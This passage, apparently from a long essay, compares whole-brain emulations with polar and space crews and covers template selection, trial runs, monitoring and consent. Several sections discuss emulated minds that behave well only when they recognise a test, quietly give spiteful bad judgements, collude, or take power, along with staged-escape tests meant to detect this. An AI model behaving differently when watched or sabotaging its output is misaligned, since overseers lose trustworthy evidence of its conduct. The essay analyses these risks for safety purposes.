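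An operator could pause the emulation until the answer arrived, and it would not notice the wait. But the project would still lose much of the speed-up. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours of thought and raises ten questions, each of which someone outside needs an hour to answer. The person would finish in 110 hours. An emulation running 1,000 times faster would do the thinking in six minutes but would still need ten hours for the answers, so it would finish only about 11 times sooner.

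### An emulation's strains compared with a crew's

| Source of strain | A polar or space crew | An isolated emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Company | A few colleagues, and messages from home | Perhaps nobody, or only copies of the same person |
| Body and senses | Their own bodies, in dull and cramped surroundings | Whatever body and surroundings the operators provide |
| Duration | Months, with a planned end | Possibly decades or centuries |
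| Return home | Expected | No original body, if scanning destroyed it |
| Being a copy | Does not arise | Knows it, suspects it or has been deceived |
| Restarts | Do not arise | Could lose everything since the last save |
| Dependence | Mission control sends orders, advice and supplies | Operators can pause, change, copy or delete it |

A crew in a windowless hut still feels tired, hungry and warm. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. But he thought that very crude fingers, with eyes or ears, might make its life worth living and let it write novels or do mathematics. That is a fairly hopeful guess, given how many winterers become depressed with all their senses intact.

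The comparison with crews fails for very long periods of isolation. If every year of isolation carried the same 5 per cent risk of psychiatric disorder as an Antarctic winter, independently of the years before, 40 per cent of people would have fallen ill within ten years and 99 per cent within a century. The real figures could be lower, since people who cope with the first few years may be unusually robust, or higher, since strain may build up. Nobody has spent a century in isolation, so there is no evidence to show which is more likely.

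A reader of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* rejected the comparison with astronauts because an astronaut who survives gets to go home. Astronauts and their families also live through the same months, whereas an emulation that had worked for ten years at 1,000 times normal speed would find that less than four days had passed outside. The husband of the woman who was scanned would still be grieving for her in that same week, while her emulation might no longer remember what his voice sounded like.

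Knowing that it was a copy could change how an emulation thought about its work. Christiano conceded that a person who woke up with an apparently unlimited computer would soon realise that the situation was hypothetical, and that his own views on how much hypothetical people matter would change if he were in that position. Hanson, who is more optimistic about such doubts, expects emulations to agree to occasional tests that they cannot tell from reality, and thinks that suspecting a test would make them more loyal in unusual situations. That suspicion might also make them less loyal, since someone who has decided that the outside world is not real has less reason to protect it.

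Crew records have no counterpart to restarting a mind from a backup. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation could have "partial deaths", losing only the memories made since the backup from which it was restored. The loss may seem minor if the backup is five minutes old, but if it is twenty subjective years old, the emulation loses everything it learned and every friendship it made in that time.

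An emulation would depend on its operators as astronauts depend on people in Houston, but its operators could also alter its memory. It couldn't take off a sensor to be alone, as some of the Concordia crew apparently did. Hanson points out that someone could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence. Even an emulation with kind operators couldn't check that they were kind, and it would have to live with that uncertainty for a long time.

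All this could produce resentment as well as illness. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of his scheme, a critic asked him to imagine being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a moral question. The critic thought that after ten years he might become mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. A crew that resents mission control can be rude or refuse an order, but an emulation whose only product is its judgement could do more damage by quietly giving a bad one.

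### What each remedy would cost

Christiano replied that the person would start by creating an extremely pleasant environment and a community of copies or other people to work with. That would deal with the misery, but the critic objected that someone with unlimited computing power might create an attractive companion, then other pleasures, and put off the question forever. Ending the run as soon as the answer arrived would not help much, because the person might dwell on being about to die and would have a reason never to finish.

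Another participant thought that building the community was "far too hard for one person", who would have to organise the others and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own. A real project could avoid this by starting several emulations together. Hanson expects operators to copy whole teams, which would let a project use people who already worked well together. But each extra mind needs its own hardware, which might be expensive. One reader of the davidad dialogue guessed that a single emulation would need a machine costing about $3 billion, even after large improvements in chips, though most of the factors in that estimate are also guesses. A group of different people would also face the ordinary problems of crew composition, and for much longer than a polar winter.

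Copies of one person would require only one scan, but Hanson notes that they might think too much alike for creative work. He also expects members of a large family of copies to try hard to differ from each other, because identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart. If so, a project that wanted twelve reliable copies of a calm person might find that some became less calm to set themselves apart.

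Running an emulation more slowly reduces its isolation from people outside. Hanson expects hardware cost to be roughly proportional to speed, so for the price of one emulation at 1,000 times normal speed, a project could run about 200 at five times normal speed. Either option would produce about 1,000 subjective years of thought per calendar year. The 200 would have each other's company, and a reply that took a supervisor one minute would feel like five minutes to them. But the project would lose the ability to do long chains of work that must be done in order. During a four-year lead, each slower emulation would have 20 subjective years, and some proofs may need a longer sequence of steps than fits in that time, however many people work on them.

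Short runs remove more of the strain than either of these. A spur that lives for an hour won't get bored with its colleagues or miss home much. Hanson estimates that spurs also cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to run them while they rest. But the project gives up what each spur would have learned. If a project restarted a researcher every subjective month, Salamon's 4,000 years would become 48,000 one-month runs. Each copy would have to start by reading its predecessors' notes. If that took a week, the project would lose about a quarter of its working time, and more as the notes got longer.

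Short runs may be the only kind available at first. Dalrymple said in the 2023 discussion that emulations made by any process he knew of probably couldn't learn or form memories. They would resemble Henry Molaison (the patient H.M.), who could not form lasting new memories after brain surgery. Such an emulation would never experience a long mission as long, but it couldn't build on last month's results. Dalrymple thought it might still be useful if people can divide hard problems into small enough pieces, though he was unsure whether they can. Another participant objected that an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't learn anything new would not write groundbreaking papers. Dalrymple was no longer pursuing the plan.

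Short runs also require someone to end many minds. In Hanson's economy, emulations regard this as choosing not to remember part of the day, and he expects competition to favour those who can think that way. Others may disagree, and the law might side with them. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes Sandberg's warning that if ending a failed emulation is wrong, operators could be left with many "patients" who use up resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. If Hanson is right about costs, an operator could keep a patient running at normal speed for a thousandth of the price of running it at 1,000 times that speed, which would solve the budget problem but not cure the patient.

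### Whether the same person comes out at the end

If a project avoids short runs, centuries of subjective time could change a person's values. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries. In 1994 he acknowledged that emulations might reach an unknown limit after a few hundred or a thousand years and go mad. He would keep backups of younger versions, which would protect the project's investment in their training but wouldn't help the older copy.

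A sane emulation could still come to want different things. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) argues that apparently technical choices in Christiano's scheme could determine the emulation's eventual values. One such choice is whether to model hunger. The essay's author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave it out, but being able to feel hunger may be part of why people sympathise with those who suffer. Over hundreds of subjective years, this choice could completely change the values that result, as could the choice of when to stop.

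One reply to this worry is that people usually approve of how their values have changed. Most people of forty would not want to return to the opinions they held at twenty, and few hate the person they were. Values also seem to become more stable in adulthood. An emulation's change of mind could be called learning if its reasons were ones its template would have accepted.

A person who approves of a change in her values already holds the new ones, so her approval is weak evidence that the change was good. Suppose that someone replaces a tenth of what she cares about every decade. If the changes accumulate, she has 35 per cent of her original values left after a century and almost none after a thousand years. Every version of her might approve of the small change that produced it, even if the first would be horrified by the last. If her values mostly fluctuate around a fixed centre, she would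 stay much closer to where she began, but nobody has lived long enough to show which happens. It also matters which values change. A researcher can still do the job if she stops loving opera, but she is dangerous if she stops caring whether people outside survive.

An operator could check how an emulation has changed by starting the original saved copy and showing it what the older one now believes, which is impossible in ordinary life. But an older copy that had spent 500 years on its arguments might persuade the younger one of almost anything. Someone in power could keep restoring an emulation from disk so that its goals never changed, a blunter remedy that Salamon also mentions as a danger. Even that might fail if each new copy read the last one's notes, since a persuasive mistake could survive in them.

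## Choosing an emulation template step by step

A project choosing a template could follow the same steps as a space agency until the scan. It could then start the emulation many times and observe how it behaves, which no agency can do with a candidate. But existing scanning methods destroy the brain. An agency can send a rejected finalist home, while a project that rejected someone after the scan would be left with only their saved mind. The project would therefore have to make its gravest decision, whom to scan, before it could use its best method, relying on interviews, tests and references that predict crew performance only weakly.

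Everything below is inference, since nobody has chosen a template yet.

### What would count as success

Gunderson judged winterers by asking leaders and crewmates whom they would choose for another expedition. An operator could use the same test to choose which copies to restart, but it would probably prefer the pleasant ones that agreed with it. Crewmates' opinions would also be hard to replace, because only another emulation would know what the run was like, and if it came from the same template, its rating would be close to a self-assessment.

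A template project would need one criterion for the quality of the work and another for serious failures, such as falsifying results, trying to escape or breaking down. Gunderson could leave serious failures out of his measure of success, but a copy that did good research for fifty years and then hid one dangerous result would have failed at the job, however high its average rating. The project should write both criteria down before it meets any candidates, or the panel may adjust them to suit a favourite.

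### Who would agree to be scanned

A sceptic commenting on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* in 2023 predicted that few people would volunteer for destructive scanning and that anyone who did would be "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic". Another commenter replied that the existence of astronauts seemed to disprove this, and said they would rather risk death to enter cyberspace than to go to the Moon. They imagined "uploadonauts", the best people of a young civilisation, who would train for what they might experience before setting out on a dangerous mission for humanity. The idea inspired an attempt at recruitment posters in the style of 1960s NASA.

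The sceptic thought the comparison with astronauts failed because astronauts do not face certain physical death followed by an uncertain revival with an altered and probably degraded mind. They either survive and can go home, or die quickly and completely. The sceptic accepted that some people would volunteer, but said very few of them would also be good at research, as the project required. The other participant answered that people had gone to war, climbed Everest and flown early aeroplanes at terrible risk, and that while some of them were fanatics, others were sane people who valued something above their own survival.

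Astronaut recruitment shows that healthy people volunteer for danger. It is much weaker evidence of how many would accept the certain loss of their bodies, since everyone who applies to NASA hopes to come back. The sceptic's point about numbers is harder to answer. Suppose 1,000 people could do the job and 2 per cent of them volunteer. If the panel uses assessments with a validity of 0.3 to pick the best of those 20, it can expect someone 0.56 standard deviations better than the average volunteer. With a hundred applicants for each place, the gain would be about 0.80. The average volunteer may also differ from other researchers in ways that no assessment measures.

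Someone else in the discussion suggested recruiting people who were about to die. They would give up less, so their reasons for volunteering would be easier to understand. But the scan would capture a brain affected by illness, drugs and perhaps fear, and there would be little time to assess a dying applicant, which normally takes months. A project could instead assess people while they were healthy and scan them only if they became terminally ill, though it might wait decades for its first template.

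### Psychiatric screening before and after the scan

A structured psychiatric interview would carry over almost unchanged, except in how it handles a wish to die. Psychiatrists normally treat that wish as a warning sign, but Live Science compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, so every applicant would be asking for something that worries an examiner. The examiner would have to separate people who looked forward to life as an emulation from people who would be content if the scan failed. It might help to ask applicants whether they would still volunteer if the chance of success were 1 per cent.

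An emulation project has good reason to screen applicants more strictly than NASA does, because every copy would inherit any illness the examiners missed. But stricter examiners also turn away more healthy applicants, which would hurt a project with only 20 volunteers.

Psychiatrists would also have to examine the copies, because at high speed an examination would soon be out of date. A fault in the scan or the model might give some copies symptoms that the template never had. Sandberg warned in Live Science that early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom people would have a duty to look after. According to BioEdge, he thinks it best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. A project that followed this rule would need to arrange care for damaged emulations before it made its first scan.

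### Testing the person and then the copy

Personality and ability tests used in selection would also provide a baseline for checking the emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose measuring an emulation's fidelity by comparing its behaviour with the original person's across a wide range of skills. The original could not be retested after a destructive scan, so the template would have to take the tests several times beforehand to show how much her scores normally vary. If her memory score ranged from 48 to 55 and the copy scored 40, the copying would be the likely cause of the lower score.

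Small errors in an emulation could have large effects. Software that reconstructs a brain from images misses some connections between nerve cells, and Linssen and Koene point out that this could erase or distort memories. They also describe a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. People with one common variant of the gene tend to have better working memory. An emulation with slightly wrong dopamine settings might think less clearly than the woman who passed the tests.

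Accuracy also costs money. Halving the interval between a model's updates typically doubles the computation. A project that tested an accurate version and then ran a cheaper one would have to repeat the tests, just as a space agency would have to test an astronaut's sister before sending her instead.

Selectors would also need to look for qualities that matter little in a crew. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and suitable views about personal identity. Someone who sees deletion as death might spend the run trying to prevent it, while someone who sees it as like forgetting an evening might accept it calmly. Philosophers disagree about who is right. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine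 destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies.

Shulman adds that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on what she cared about. An operator might find such willingness very useful, but it also fairly describes the fanatic the sceptic feared.

Docility is tempting for similar reasons. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that self-interested creators could copy docile people and then treat the copies as slaves, unless morality or the law stopped them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that copies of one unusually compliant person could form an enormous exploited underclass. Even a project with no moral scruples should hesitate to choose a docile person, because a copy that obeys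 whoever is in charge would also obey someone who stole the file.

### Endurance and restraint

A winter at Concordia shows whether someone stays sane and civil among the same eleven people, but it gives them very few chances to harm anyone outside the station. An emulation that thinks faster than its supervisors, or whose advice determines how a powerful AI behaves, might have such chances every day.

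A good rating after a polar winter is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that untrustworthy people are less likely to get one. Suppose that 90 per cent of people who would use great power well get good ratings, and so do 80 per cent of those who would abuse it. If the two groups are equally common among candidates, a good rating raises the probability that a candidate is trustworthy from 50 to 53 per cent.

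Some traits that help in isolation could make someone a worse candidate for emulation. Winterers who wanted little affection from others tended to do better, but someone who doesn't mind what others think of her has one less reason to restrain herself. A panel would learn more from people the candidate has had power over. Her former students and junior colleagues would know whether she took credit for their work and whether she gave way when someone overruled her. Even so, running a laboratory of thirty people is a small test compared with the role some proposals would give an emulation.

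Cole Wyeth and Wei Dai, who both write about AI alignment, discussed the larger test online in 2025. Wyeth hoped to emulate more than ten people early on. If necessary, he would choose the first few batches for their philosophical competence, to avoid making a misconception about values permanent. Dai was afraid of what people might do with the resources of entire stars or galaxies. He agreed that careful selection would relieve this concern, but he expected many people to oppose it because the candidates would not represent humanity's views and would, for instance, include far too large a share of atheists.

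Dai also asked why the first emulations would upload anyone else once they had gained power. Wyeth said he could not guarantee that they would, but that if he were among them, he would not take sole control and would try to upload many rationalists (members of an online community interested in reasoning and AI) in the second batch. He may well mean it, but his second batch would come largely from one community, and everyone else would be relying on what he said before he had power.

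Dai found uploading carefully chosen people "somewhat ok", but much scarier than his own plan of pausing AI for at least several decades while people made progress in philosophy. One reason was that power corrupts. Another was that selfish values might be correct, or careful thinkers might tend to arrive at them, in which case choosing better philosophers would not help.

### Three hundred trial runs

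A project could improve on the agencies most in how it observes candidates. JAXA watched ten finalists for a week, whereas a project could start copies from one saved state and give each a year of the real work. Shulman would add psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software to learn where the copies' loyalties lie. Caplan imagined a harsher trial, in which an employer gives a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives to excel and uses the results to learn what every later copy can do.

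Trials would probably measure ordinary performance far better than selection tests do. If a project scanned five people and trial runs predicted each person's job performance with a validity of 0.9, the best of the five would be about 1.05 standard deviations above their average. That is a bigger gain than an agency could expect from taking the top 1 per cent on a test with a validity of 0.3. But the other four would have given up their bodies without being chosen.

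Rare failures take far more runs to detect. If each run independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance that 300 runs all succeed is 4.9 per cent. A project that saw no failures in 300 runs could therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent.

| Clean runs of one subjective year | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Time needed at 1,000 times normal speed, one run after another |
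|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 days |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11 days |
| 300 | 1% | 110 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 years |

This limit applies only to the conditions and length of the test. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century and 98 per cent over 400 years, the lower end of the range in Salamon's arms-race example. If trouble usually starts in the second year, a one-year trial will usually miss it.

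A project in a hurry could also mislead itself by testing templates until one passes. If one run in 300 fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the project might drop that template and test another. If it tests twenty templates that each have a 1 per cent failure rate, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will complete all 300 runs without a failure by luck.

The runs must also be independent. The copies can share a template, because the project is testing the template. But if a computer starts each run from the same state, with the same inputs and random numbers, it will repeat the same year 300 times. Superficial changes, such as different furniture, would not help much. If the 300 runs contain only ten different situations, and the copies always react to each situation in the same way, they count as only ten runs, and the limit returns to 26 per cent.

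### Copies that recognise a test

JAXA's finalists knew about the cameras and behaved accordingly. A copy would remember volunteering and could guess that trials came before the real work. Suppose copies recognise nine tests in ten and always behave well when they do. Then 300 clean runs would put an upper limit of about 10 per cent, rather than 1 per cent, on their failure rate in situations they mistake for real work. If they recognised every test, no number of runs would set a limit.

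To prevent this, an operator would have to deceive the copies thoroughly. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company often tricks her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. It also stages betrayals and bereavements to see whether her goals survive them. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again.

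Bradley and Saad do not predict that a typical emulation would live this way. But a company probably has no other way to find out what Emma would do with real power. The adjustments also undermine selection, because after enough of them the copy is no longer the person the panel chose.

Looking inside a copy's brain might show that it suspected a test, an advantage JAXA's psychologists did not have. But nobody can yet read suspicion or loyalty from a wiring diagram, and researchers might need many emulations to learn how.

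### What the trials would cost the copies

If emulations are conscious, someone lives through every trial. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so 300 one-year trials would produce 300 years of it. If copies developed psychiatric disorders as often as Antarctic winterers, about 15 of the 300 copies would develop one.

Three hundred years in isolation is not a huge amount by polar standards, since Antarctic station crews together probably spend more than that in a single winter. But winterers agree to go, know roughly what will happen, and come home. A copy in a hidden test may have none of these protections, and the operator may delete it at the end. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would require about 30,000 subjective years.

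Bradley and Saad argue that deleting such copies would wrong them, as killing a person normally does. They reject the defence that a copy might be dangerous, because the company created the danger. Backups do not solve the problem, since the company would have to decide which states to save and then make sure nobody ever destroyed them.

Bostrom and Shulman see a better use for saved copies. An operator could preserve early minds and compensate them once it no longer needed such strict safety measures. But Bradley and Saad point out that benefiting one copy does not make up for wronging another. If an operator deleted a copy that had suffered through a year of tests, then restored the original scan and gave it a pleasant life, the operator would be compensating someone who had never suffered. To compensate the copies it tested, the operator would have to save all 300 as they were at the end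 of their trials.

A project could reduce the harm by testing copies on real but low-stakes work and giving those that do well more responsibility over time. JAXA does something similar with its recruits during training. The copies would have a purpose beyond being tested, and nobody would have to lie to them about where they were. But an operator cannot learn from low-stakes work how copies would behave with great power, so giving up deception would mean accepting more uncertainty about the failures that matter most.

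### Six people or six copies

Wyeth thought having several emulations would offer some protection against a bad choice. If some of the early ones turned out to be "evil sociopaths", he expected the others to band together and enforce norms. This would work only if the others did not have the same fault.

The table compares crews of six in which every member has a 5 per cent risk of a breakdown. In the third row, half of each copy's risk comes from a cause that affects all six.

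| Crew | At least one breaks down | At least four do | All six do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different people, independent risks | 26% | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 64 million |
| Three people, two copies of each, and each pair fails together | 14% | 0.7% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Six copies, half the risk shared | 17% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Six copies that fail alike | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All four crews average 0.3 breakdowns. Which is safest depends on how much damage one member could do. If any member could release a dangerous result alone, six identical copies would be the best choice, with only a 5 per cent chance that anyone broke down. If the healthy members could restrain or replace the others, six different people would be far safer.

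Different people are also better than copies of one person at catching each other's errors. If the template has a blind spot, five copies checking a sixth copy's proof will probably miss the same mistake. The copies may get along very well, but that could make it easier for them to drift together from the agreed aims. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company runs groups of Emma's copies together and gives them apparent chances to collude or to report one another. A project would need tests like these because individual trials cannot show what a group will do.

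It could also try to make the copies less alike. Shulman suggests giving copies of one emulation different kinds of education to see which works best. The same method might produce a more varied crew, though it might not remove a weakness the template had before the scan.

Emulations of six different people would still run on the same software. If it handled sleep or memory wrongly, all six might fail at the same time, and the first row of the table would be far too optimistic. A careful project would vary the software as well as the people, though it would then have to test each combination.

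### Monitoring at 1,000 times normal speed

Most of the advice on monitoring a distant crew would still apply, but the schedule would be difficult.

NASA gives space station crews a private 15-minute psychological conference every two weeks. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through two weeks in 20 minutes. The operator would then have to slow it to normal speed for 15 minutes so that a human psychologist could talk to it. Each cycle would take 35 minutes, which would reduce the overall speed-up to about 570. In an eight-hour shift, the psychologist would hold about 14 conferences, covering six months of the emulation's life.

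An emulated psychologist could keep up, but the project would have to select her too, and she would be as isolated as her patients.

Operators could also monitor the copies' thoughts directly, if they learned how, but Bradley and Saad count constant surveillance among the wrongs done to Emma. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to inspect private computers that might help. A digital inspector with full access would report only whether it had found a crime, then forget everything else it saw. An inspector of emulations could report danger or distress in the same way.

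### Consent, stopping and support

A person would sign the consent form for a scan, but her copy would do the work. The copy would remember agreeing but might feel differently after waking up in a computer. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not have to work unless it consents. A project could therefore ask each copy before its run begins. If it asked a hundred copies separately and all of them agreed, the template had probably meant it. If fifteen refused, her consent was less firm than it had seemed, and an operator who deleted those fifteen would only be creating the appearance of full agreement.

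Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone could get informed consent from Emma, because the tests depend on deceiving her. They add that the company could not have asked her before she existed. A project that scanned one adult could at least ask that person before the scan whether they accepted hidden tests, just as patients in a drug trial agree not to be told whether they are taking a placebo.

This comparison is limited because the patients know the two possibilities, whereas the template would be agreeing to false escapes and perhaps false friendships that she could not foresee. Her copies would also remember agreeing, which would make them harder to fool. Bradley and Saad also point out that consent may not last, since a copy fifty subjective years into a run might no longer want what the template wanted when she signed the form. They compare the evidence a company would need with the strict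 standard for people who donate a kidney to a stranger, because in both cases someone else gets most of the benefit.

A copy could stop work sooner than any astronaut, since nobody would have to send a ship. The operator might then pause it, delete it or let it live on at normal speed. Gizmodo raises the questions of whether people would store an emulation indefinitely and whether it has a right to live in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society. The person chosen as the template should know the answers before the scan.

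If stopping meant deletion, an exhausted copy would probably say nothing, because it would have to die to rest. An indefinite pause might frighten it nearly as much. It would be better to let copies rest, change jobs, or retire and run at normal speed with company, and to count how often they asked, since a sudden increase could mean something was wrong. The operator might still have to keep retired copies that knew how to build something dangerous away from the public, and it should tell the template that too.

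Good intentions among the staff would not be enough. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds depends more on how people design institutions than on individual ethics. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like child protective services, because people could imprison or mistreat a digital mind inside a computer without anyone noticing. A project could give this job to a financially independent committee, like the one Yoon wants for South Korea's polar stations.

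The committee would also have to act quickly. At 1,000 times normal speed, a copy that waited a week for help, as the crew at Jang Bogo reportedly did, would experience 19 years of waiting. Whoever received its complaint would therefore need the authority to pause the run before investigating.
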